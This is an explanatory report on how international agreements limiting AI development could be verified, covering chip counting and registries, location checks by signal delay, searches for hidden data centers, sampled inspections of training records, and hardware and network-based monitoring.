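# Verifying international agreements that limit AI development

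## What a treaty would limit and what has to be checked

Verification of an international AI agreement is how member states find out whether the others are keeping to its terms. No treaty that limits AI development exists, so the writing on the subject since 2023 mostly proposes ways to count the specialized chips on which AI runs, find data centers that nobody reported, check what the reported chips computed, and learn from people with inside knowledge. A government that slows its AI work while a rival secretly carries on falls behind, so if it cannot tell what the rival is doing, it may refuse a deal that both sides would have preferred. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, the textbook game in which two players who cannot trust each other both end up worse off. They also point to the late Cold War,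 when new ways of checking missiles helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty possible.

### The rules a treaty could contain

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly using huge amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Both consist almost entirely of simple arithmetic, which engineers count in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. The most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10^25 FLOP to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). An AI chip such as NVIDIA's H100 sustains perhaps 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second in practice. At that rate, training such a system would take one chip about 800 years but 10,000 chips about a month, so developers train large models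 in data centers, on thousands of chips wired together. In the field, "compute" means both this computing capacity and the amount of calculation done with it.

The simplest rule bans training runs above a set number of FLOP, or requires a license for them. A draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute takes this approach. The United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts dangerous research and the scale of training but keeps current, safe applications available. A treaty could also limit the size, number or location of data centers, or the speed of the links between chips. Or it could leave scale unrestricted and require tests before deployment. A state would have to measure, for example, how much a model helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and hold back wide release until it had dealt with the risk.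 *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a weaker agreement, in which the United States and China promise only to declare training runs above a threshold and to let each other monitor them. This would provide warning time without requiring anyone to stop.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that most of the checking is the same for all of these rules. The verifier has to learn which models, data and code a state actually used, and can then run whatever test the rule calls for. Verification can't show whether the rule itself was a good one. A model trained under the cap, for example, may still be dangerous.

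### Why proposals center on chips

AI development needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are files that take up almost no space and that anyone can copy. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects, and AI chips are so much better for this work than ordinary processors that a serious competitor can hardly do without them. They are also expensive, and Baker and colleagues describe frontier AI work as a billion-dollar industrial undertaking. A large cluster needs a lot of power and cooling, and its chips come from a supply chain that runs through a few firms. Inspectors could measure electricity instead of counting chips, but electricity has so many other uses that accounting for it would intrude on far more of a country's activity.

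Baker and colleagues consider only "large-scale" compute, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Inspectors would not check home computers or small laboratories, but the scheme also would not cover whatever a state can do with a few hundred chips.

### Four questions and six layers

In their framework a prover, usually a government answering for the companies on its territory, declares its large clusters of AI chips and what it used them for. A verifier, which could be another government or an international body, then checks the declaration. It has to answer four questions:

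- Did the prover really do the work it reported, in the way it reported?
- Does that work meet the rules?
- Do the reported uses account for everything the known data centers did?
- Does the prover have hidden data centers, or a large scattered stock of chips, that it never declared?

If the answers are yes, yes, yes and no, then no large-scale violation can have taken place. A state that wants to cheat will pick the route least likely to be discovered, so the verifier's overall chance of catching it is roughly the lowest of its chances across the four questions. If the verifier has a 90% chance of catching false reports but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data center, its overall chance is about 30%, and better reporting checks would not raise it. A state might also cheat a little on several questions at once, with each piece too small to notice, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting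 the threshold for each check lower than the treaty's own.

They then propose six "layers", each a set of methods that could in principle answer all four questions without help from the others:

1. **On-chip security features:** functions built into the AI chips keep a reliable record of what the chips ran.
2. **Network taps:** devices that both sides have vetted intercept the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work.
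3. **Analog sensors:** instruments such as power meters give an estimate of how much computing took place, which should match the total of the declared work.
4. **Whistleblower programs:** employees who know of a violation get a protected way to report it and a reason to do so.
5. **Interviews:** inspectors question staff and look for accounts that do not fit together.
6. **National intelligence:** a state's own agencies gather evidence through informants, hacking and intercepted signals.

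The value of having six layers depends on how independent they are. If two layers each miss half of all violations, and do so for unrelated reasons, together they miss a quarter. If a state can defeat both with the same trick, together they still miss half. The three layers that rely on people could start fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

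Wasil and colleagues sort verification methods by whose permission they need. Some, which arms controllers call national technical means, need no consent from the suspected state. Wasil and colleagues include satellite images, energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and, less conventionally, whistleblowers in this group. Other methods depend on inspectors being allowed to visit data centers, chip factories or AI developers. The rest need special hardware, such as chips that report their location or raise an alert when used for a forbidden purpose, so they also need manufacturers to cooperate.

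A state acting alone can begin searching for hidden data centers and can estimate roughly how much computing capacity a rival is building, but it cannot see what the chips compute. Harack and colleagues conclude that checking this requires the rival to take part. They judge that rules on data-center computation could not be verified if a treaty began today, but could be after five years of serious preparation.

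### What arms control has to teach

The closest thing to chip accounting is the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Krawec (2026) describes the process in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. A facility counts and measures all its nuclear material and sends the agency a list of the type, quantity, form and location of each item, along with any changes since the last report. The agency checks whether the state's figures add up and compares them with its inspectors' findings and outside information. A discrepancy may mean that material was lost or diverted. Krawec considers a confidential inventory of the hardware in each data center an obvious counterpart, but rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand one.

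Two rivals can also inspect each other directly. Under the INF Treaty, about thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. START, the 1991 treaty that cut the two countries' long-range nuclear arsenals, combined on-site inspections with a promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites and other national technical means. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examined 33 arms-control treaties and found ten such promises, all in treaties between two parties. Including one in an AI treaty with many members would be new. Such a treaty would probably also need its own inspectorate, because mutual inspection becomes unmanageable with more than a few members.

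A right to inspect may go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, but no member ever has. Accusing a state is a hostile act, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that formal challenges tend not to happen when a great power backs the suspect. For AI, they propose that anomalies in monitoring data trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. States would still have to negotiate in advance what counts as an anomaly, but that may be an easier argument to have.

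Daley considers the early 1963 negotiation over a complete ban on nuclear tests the most instructive failure. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides needed inspections to settle doubtful cases. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. Each government chose its number by weighing how much doubt it could accept against how much spying it would tolerate, not by a seismological calculation. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Opponents of a ban also emphasized that a country could muffle the shock by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. The technique was real, but they assumed the conditions most favorable to cheating. Daley expects the same from opponents of a compute limit, who will be able to present every conceivable evasion as proof that the whole agreement is worthless.

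### Transparency against security

The dispute over three or seven inspections reflected a problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use to explain why arms control is so rare. A state has to reveal enough to show that it complies, but the access this requires may also reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a war. The conflict is mild for missile silos, which are large, fixed and have only one use, but severe for biotechnology. The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building around it is full of trade secrets.

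AI data centers fall somewhere between the two. They are big and conspicuous, but one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research and a military program in the same week. An inspector who checks whether a training run stayed under a cap could also learn how fast the country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organizes its work. Daley fears a spiral in which the inspected state restricts access to protect its secrets and the restriction creates more doubt, which leads the other side to ask for more access. Better analysis may not help, because software that can find a violation in sparse data can also find secrets there.

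Most proposals would use a secure computer, trusted by both sides, that takes in a great deal of information and releases very little, perhaps only the word "pass" or "fail". Daley considers it unproven that such a filter could hold up against a hostile state. Baker and colleagues think states could declare the locations of their data centers, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Information about what the chips inside are doing is far more sensitive.

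### Proving that nothing happened

A state can show that it carried out a training run by producing the model and the records, but it has no comparable evidence that it did nothing else. The usual workaround is accounting. If the verifier knows how much a set of chips could have computed, and the declared work uses all of it, the chips had no capacity left for a secret run. How well this works depends on how precise the measurement is. If a site has 100,000 chips and the verifier's estimate is off by 5%, the error is equivalent to 5,000 chips. At the rate given above, those chips could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, several times what the largest models of 2024 required.

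The verifier lacks even this for hidden data centers, because it does not know what the total should be. It can only search until a secret site of a given size is improbable, then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence as a level a verifier might accept.

### Where chips differ from uranium

Verifying limits on AI differs from the IAEA's nuclear inspections in several ways. Inspectors can measure how enriched a batch of uranium is, which shows how close it is to being usable in a bomb. A chip that has just trained a cyberweapon is indistinguishable from one that has trained a medical model, so counting chips gives much weaker assurance than measuring uranium. Physics also sets the amount of material a bomb needs, while the compute needed for a given AI capability falls as algorithms improve, and some new abilities come from heavier use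 of a finished model with no new training. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit could hold indefinitely. Timing also matters more for AI, because a finished model is a file, and discovering an illegal training run is of little use once someone has copied the model.

Staffing would be harder. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. The strategic setting may also be less favorable. Some nuclear treaties rested on rough parity, with each side able to destroy the other. Daley notes that a country has little reason to accept even a duty to give warning if it believes that a lead in AI would be permanent.

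### The diplomatic situation

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a deliberate slowdown would require, but did not call for a pause. Governments have so far agreed to talk. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. He presented this as a channel for communication, not a treaty, and the American side kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Days later, Presidents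 Trump and Xi agreed to a regular AI dialogue and an incident channel, which Xinhua confirmed from the Chinese side (*Urgent*, 2026), although Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to Bessent, when the two met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That same week, the US tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The most direct work on verification between the two countries is unofficial. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by US, Chinese and other authors that the Safe AI Forum published on November 24, discusses oversight, technical proof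 and shared infrastructure as complementary ways to check a claim. It calls for more research and testing to find arrangements that both countries could accept.

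## Counting AI chips and finding hidden data centers

A verifier cannot tell that chips are missing unless it knows how many there should be, so most proposals start counting at the factory. Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that fewer than 20 plants make cutting-edge AI chips. These plants depend on specialized equipment, notably the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. Scher and Thiergart think that if inspectors monitored both the plants and the machines, a treaty could probably prevent secret chip production for years, unless another way of making chips became practical.

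### From the factory to the registry

Inspectors at a plant would record how many working chips it produces and the serial number of each. They would also have to monitor the chips that fail testing, because a state could otherwise write off good chips as defective and keep them. After other firms package the chip with memory and build it into a server, the buyer would enter the chip in a registry of owners and locations. Anyone who resold it would have to report the new owner and address. Scher and Thiergart rate a registry as highly feasible within a year. As in nuclear accounting, the number of chips in the registry should equal the number produced minus the number destroyed.

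The chips already in use are a bigger problem. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of the millions that existed. They propose compiling one from owners' declarations and with help from the few companies that make the chips, and they expect this to locate "a significant fraction" of them. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the US Commerce Department to track sales of American chips, which would help build this record. But a state that expects a treaty has a motive to hide chips before the first count, and even a perfect count of chips leaving factories after that would not reveal them.

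The registry also needs a definition of an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart borrow the one in US export controls, which depends on performance and on whether the maker markets the chip for data centers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of their work adds that states will have to revise the definition as algorithms improve.

### Inspectors or remote checks

Inspectors can then visit sites to check that the chips are where the register puts them, without looking at every chip. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips and its owner has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If the owner moved only 100 chips, 300 checks would find a missing one just 26% of the time, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%. An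 owner with advance warning could also bring the chips back for the visit. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest cameras and perimeter controls where routine visits would be too infrequent. They also suggest moving AI chips into a small number of buildings, which would be easier to monitor. Companies could still own the chips and use them remotely.

The alternative is a chip that proves its location to a distant server. This is less intrusive, because nobody has to enter the building and the check may reveal only the chip's general area. But the hardware must withstand a hostile government with unlimited physical access to it, and Scher and Thiergart thought such hardware was at least two years away. A quicker option is to fit a small secure processor beside each existing chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone opens it. They estimated that this would take one or two years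 to develop and another to produce and install. Each side would also have to be confident that the other had not built in a secret way around it.

Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors access can often make up for technology that isn't ready yet. An inspector with a list and a camera can already do what a tamper-proof chip might do later. This seems right for locating chips, since reading a serial number is simple. The difficulty is political, since they assume worldwide political will like that of the United States after the September 11 attacks. They recommend pursuing both inspector access and new technology.

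### How leaky tracking is today

Smuggling gives some idea of how well anyone keeps track of chips now. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites estimates that more than a million Nvidia chips have reached China through gray markets since then. Nvidia had deliberately made these chips less powerful, so they aren't equivalent to a million H100s. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in March 2026 for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on December 3 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips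 into China.

A treaty might work better than American export controls. China has no duty to help enforce those controls, but a treaty would make it answerable for every AI chip on its territory. However, a government that hides chips has more resources than a smuggling ring, and Scher and Thiergart assume that it might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

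The time a chip takes to reply to a server limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives t milliseconds after the server sends a message, the chip is at most 150t km away, since the signal has to travel both ways. For example, a reply to a server in Singapore after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km, which rules out mainland China, more than 2,000 km to the north. With several servers, each limit defines a circle around a server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. Signals in optical fiber travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum, and network equipment adds further delay, so a chip appears farther away than it is even if nobody deliberately delays its reply. The servers therefore have to be fairly close to the chip to narrow down its location.

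The server also has to identify which chip replied. It can send a fresh random number, which the chip signs with a private key, a secret number stored inside the chip. A cheater can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* explains that interfering with the timing can therefore only enlarge the area where the chip could be.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early comparison of methods, found this approach the most promising. Engineers have demonstrated it on H100s. According to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 servers would give good accuracy worldwide, and Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update.

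The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough for export controls, where the main concern is which country a chip is in, but under a treaty the building matters too. If a state trucked 10,000 chips from a declared data center to a secret one across town, they could all still pass the location check. An unplugged chip sends no reply, so the verifier would have to send someone to find out whether it is broken or gone.

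The signed reply shows where the key is, which may not be where the chip is. Someone who extracts the key can install it in a computer at the permitted address and use that computer to send replies in place of the chip, which could be in another country. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from the most capable states. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical variations in its hardware, which are harder to copy than a key. Their prototype recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

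Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company's regional customers or belong to a training cluster run by a middleman with ties to China. The article also argues that real-time tracking is infeasible at scale. The demonstrations weaken the claim about feasibility, but the point about context still holds, so a treaty would need separate checks on who uses the chips and for what.

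### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own tool

The United States is close to making some form of chip tracking compulsory for exports. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that they could implement them, according to an interview summarized in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach the Act to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Act was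 not yet law as of December 4.

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House committee passed gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The department may choose signal-delay checks, but it may settle for periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, so a buyer could prepare for the auditors.

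On November 30, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies whose business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia has not given a start date. The software uses server data and signal delay to judge whether chips are where they should be. It covers more than 100,000 chips so far, at most a few percent of the millions in use. It relies on signed statements that Nvidia reportedly supports only on its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the H100.

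Both measures serve American export control, so they do not cover chips inside the United States or chips that Chinese companies make. A treaty would have to cover both groups of chips. China would also have little reason to trust location reports from an American company's software unless Chinese engineers could examine the software.

### Rented chips

A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without moving any of them, and a developer could divide its work among several cloud providers so that none of them sees the full scale of it. Know-your-customer rules, modeled on those for banks, address this by making providers identify their customers and report large orders. The nearest American rule now in force is narrower. Since November 19, 2026, an overseas data center has needed a US license to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies with headquarters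 in China, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). An H100 scores almost 16,000 points on the scale that US export controls use, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Operators already above the limit have until February 17, 2027 to comply. A provider has to find out where its customers are based, but the rule does not make it identify everyone who rents a large cluster. The Commerce Department issued the rule as an interim final rule, and Nvidia has urged Congress to give it explicit backing in law, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia also reportedly demands customer lists from neoclouds before it allocates chips to them, so some of this screening already happens by private contract.

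### Looking for hidden sites

A data center housing many chips that are missing from the register would need a lot of power. An H100 draws about 1.4 kW, including its share of the server, network and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them draws 140 MW, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Supplying this much power normally requires a high-voltage line and a substation, or a power plant next to the site. Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat, which the site has to release through rows of fans or cooling towers.

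Satellites can photograph this equipment, and infrared sensors can detect its heat. The research group Epoch AI estimates the capacity of large data centers from satellite images, building permits and company announcements. These surveys work well for sites that nobody is trying to hide. An image can show how much cooling a building has, but not which chips are inside. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of tens of thousands of data centers worldwide, of which only a small fraction are likely to hold AI chips, so a state could hide a secret cluster inside an ordinary data center. It could also put the cluster beside a smelter, since other industries use power on this scale too.

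Records can narrow the search. Grid data may show a large load with no obvious customer, customs data may show shipments of servers or transformers, and bank records may lead to a front company. But a government can get around each of these. It can power the site with its own generators instead of the public grid, and if it buys chips and electrical equipment from domestic firms, there may be no customs record.

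How easily a hidden data center can be found depends mostly on its size. Scher and Thiergart think that searching for buildings might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered. At 1.4 kW per chip, a site of that size draws about 70 MW. A site with 10,000 chips draws 14 MW, no more than many factories. They conclude that searching for secret data centers is worthwhile but unlikely to be the main method of verification, and that tracking the chips themselves is more reliable.

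### AI 2040 and the chips nobody tracks

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the most ambitious plan that depends on chip tracking. The project calls it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), an outside summary, describes a joint system that tracks 98.5% of chips through audited "whitesites". The percentage is second-hand, but it is a useful target to test.

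Suppose the world has AI chips equivalent to 20 million H100s, a round number chosen for illustration. The untracked 1.5% would be 300,000 chips. At 40% utilization, each performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, so if someone gathered them all together, in 180 days they could do

300,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 180 × 86,400 ≈ 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP.

That is dozens of times what the largest models of 2024 required. The gray-market estimate for China alone is more than three times this number of chips, though many of those were weaker. A system that tracked 98.5% of chips would be far more complete than any that exists, but it would still miss enough chips for a very large training run.

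This is close to the worst case, because the missing 1.5% would include lost and broken chips and chips held by many unconnected owners. If one government did hold all 300,000 and ran them in one place, they would draw 420 MW, and satellites would have a good chance of detecting the site. The government could avoid that by dividing the chips among 30 sites of 14 MW each, but it would then have to train one model across all of them.

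A percentage target also becomes weaker as the industry grows. If the total stock rose to 100 million H100-equivalents, a hidden 1.5% would be 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and the verifier would have to track 99.7% of the stock to keep the hidden amount at 300,000.

Supporters of the plan reply that even 100,000 hidden chips would give a state little strategic advantage while the monitored industries of both countries remained far larger. With 20 million chips in total, the tracked ones would outnumber the hidden ones by about 66 to 1. This argument is fairly convincing as long as the monitored chips are still being used to develop better models. It is weaker during the pause that the plan schedules for the mid-2030s, when a small secret project could advance while everyone else had stopped. It would also fail if states dismantled the chip industry, because the same hidden stock would then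 be a much larger share of the remaining chips.

Another objection concerns ordinary computers. The plan reportedly assumes it will take about ten years before developers can do this kind of work on hardware that nobody can track. Old server chips get cheaper and end up in private hands. Some owners of powerful home machines fear that governments will make them register their hardware or restrict what it can do. One suggestion is to design phone and laptop chips that cannot train AI. This would reduce the tracking problem, but it would also extend the kind of control these owners object to to everyone's computer.

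## Checking what declared chips have computed

A chip register tells the verifier where a state's AI chips are, but not what they ran. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how inspectors could find that out afterwards, and several later designs keep parts of the scheme. (Chinchilla is a language model that took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train.)

### Random snapshots and sampled inspections

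A large model does not fit on one chip, so during training each chip holds a piece of the weights. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware, the built-in software that the manufacturer signs, pauses at random moments and records a hash of the piece in memory. A hash is a short fingerprint that does not reveal the original file, but anyone can use it to check whether a file the owner later produces matches. The owner must also keep a training transcript containing the settings, the data in the order it was used, and copies of the weights saved at intervals.

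An inspection then goes as follows:

1. The verifier picks chips at random from the register. Inspectors visit them, or the owner ships the servers to a neutral site, which keeps foreign inspectors out of the data center.
2. Inspectors confirm each serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
3. For each hash, the owner identifies the training run it came from and hands over hashes of that run's transcript.
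4. The owner loads the real transcript into a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have secured and cut off from outside networks. The cluster repeats a few stretches of the training, each from one saved copy of the weights to the next, and checks that it arrives at nearly the same numbers. It has to allow small differences, because rounding varies from run to run.
5. Other programs in the cluster test whether the run broke the rules, and only the verdict comes out.

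Repeating a sample of the work in this way is called re-execution, and it takes far less computation than repeating the whole run. Shavit includes the physical inspection because a government with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its software protections. Most methods of defeating them damage the chip, and an inspector would have a good chance of noticing.

### How many chips to inspect

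Shavit's rule for the number of inspections is

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × Tm/T

where

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period;
- p is the probability of catching the run that the verifier wants;
- H is the size of the run, in FLOP;
- a is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day;
- C is the number of chips the owner has;
- T is the length of the run, in days;
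- Tm is the monitoring period, the number of days after the end of a run within which the verifier wants to catch it;
- f is the average number of snapshots each chip takes per day.

H/(aT) is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in T days, and dividing it by C gives the chance that a chip picked at random took part. The factor 1 − e^(−f·Tm) is the chance that a chip that took part recorded at least one snapshot during the period. The product of these two probabilities is the chance that a single inspection finds evidence. The logarithms convert this into the number of inspections that gives an overall chance p of finding evidence.

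A run of 10^25 FLOP that finishes in 30 days needs at least 1,286 chips, if each is about three times as fast as an H100 (a = 2.6 × 10^20). In a world stock of 10 million such chips, that is about one in 7,800. With one snapshot per chip every ten days on average (f = 0.1), 95% of the chips used would hold at least one snapshot from the run. A single inspection therefore has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding evidence. Catching the run with 90% probability takes about 19,000 inspections every 30 days, or about 230,000 a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, so this would take about 230 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

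The number of checks is proportional to C and inversely proportional to H. With 10 million chips, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would take 23,000 checks a year, while a limit of 10^24 FLOP would take 2.3 million checks and about 2,300 inspectors, roughly eight times as many as the IAEA had. Faster chips have the same effect as more chips, because a forbidden run needs fewer of them. If the treaty has to lower its limit as algorithms improve, inspection gets more expensive each time.

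The guarantee also applies only to runs of at least 2H. A snapshot from the first 10^25 FLOP doesn't prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped there. To catch runs of 10^25 FLOP reliably, the verifier would have to halve H and double the number of checks. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit found no straightforward way for the firmware to distinguish this work from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt for now, and the scheme gives no assurance about those.

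### Proving that a transcript is the original

Nobody has yet found a reliable way to show that the transcript an owner hands over is the true record of the run. Earlier research studied an easier problem called proof of learning, in which a developer shows that it trained a model and didn't just copy the finished one. Other researchers then produced false transcripts that passed the proposed tests. The treaty version is harder because the cheater can work from the genuine transcript, and a government might use more compute to forge a transcript than it used for the training.

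Shavit suggests two ways to make forgery riskier. The verifier can keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that the owner has to submit a transcript without knowing all the tests it must pass. The verifier can also require the owner to submit hashes of the data and settings before training starts, when the owner cannot know which weights the chips will record. This second measure is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because much of the data is generated during the run. That limitation matters more than it did in 2023 because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

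### Building the checks into chips

Shavit's chips only keep records, but other proposals would let the hardware enforce rules as well. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes a security module on each AI chip. The module would block the chip from working unless it had approved firmware and, where the rules require one, a current license. Kulp and colleagues examined two narrower tools in a 2024 RAND report on hardware-enabled governance. One is a license that expires after a set amount of processing. The other restricts a chip's fast connections to a fixed group of other chips, so that a buyer cannot combine many small purchases into a large training cluster.

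The most far-reaching proposal is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). A secure processor like the one suggested for location checks would be enclosed with the AI chip, where it would monitor what the chip does and enforce rules that the parties could later update. An open design would avoid dependence on one manufacturer. But Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, point out that states would first have to agree on the design, and they expect custom verification chips of any kind to take six to ten years.

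The main objection is that rivals have no reason to trust each other's chips. Harack and colleagues note that once a factory has made an advanced chip, nobody can check its whole structure without destroying it. Cankaya reports in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that nuclear arms controllers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

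Another problem with licensing is that whoever issues the licenses can shut down another country's data centers by withholding the renewals its chips need to run, perhaps in a dispute unrelated to AI. A government could also turn such controls on its own citizens. Shavit leaves personal computers out of the scheme partly because policing them would mean surveilling individuals.

Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already support confidential computing, which lets a program process data without revealing it to the other parties and issues an attestation, a signed statement of which software ran. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and ran it on private data from more than one of them. Harack thinks this protection is probably good enough for commercial models. It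 may not protect state secrets, because the companies that designed it were not planning for an attack by a great power.

### Network taps and a shared data center

Harack and colleagues prefer devices outside the chip. These can be much simpler, and both sides could build them together in older factories, perhaps within months. A device in the network would record hashes of the data passing through it. The owner would later load that data into a neutral data center that both sides had built and guarded, where software would check that it matched the hashes and then that it followed the rules. This is a larger version of Shavit's trusted cluster, except that the recording happens on the network cables instead of on the chips. The verifier could also keep its test questions secret, which matters if, for example, a test for biological weapons knowledge contains some of that knowledge.

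*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) has since specified such a network tap. It sits on the links between a data center and the outside world and sends the verifier only hashes. A passive splitter made of fused glass fiber gives the owner a copy of everything the verifier receives. The owner can recompute the hashes and confirm that no secrets went out with them, so neither side needs to trust the other's processor. The device has not been built yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

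The verifier then asks for the data behind a random sample of hashes. The odds are the same as for spot checks of serial numbers, so 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing an owner who misreports one record in a thousand. The number of checks needed does not depend on the total amount of traffic, so a very large data center needs no more than a small one.

Cankaya's *System Overview*, a working draft, adds re-execution, in which three small clusters inside the owner's data center repeat the same computation from the same records. Each side trusts one cluster, and a third party trusts the remaining one. A result leaves the room only if all three clusters agree. Each side can use ordinary AI chips for the heavy arithmetic even if it does not trust them, because a simpler, trusted device gives the chips the inputs but not the owner's claimed answer, so a compromised chip cannot just return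 the expected number.

Checking a computation by repeating it works only if the repeat matches the original exactly. Cankaya argues that it can if the owner records the chip type, the weights, the software, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. During inference, only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment. A software bug or a cosmic ray could still cause a mismatch, so the two governments would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches without treating every fault as a violation.

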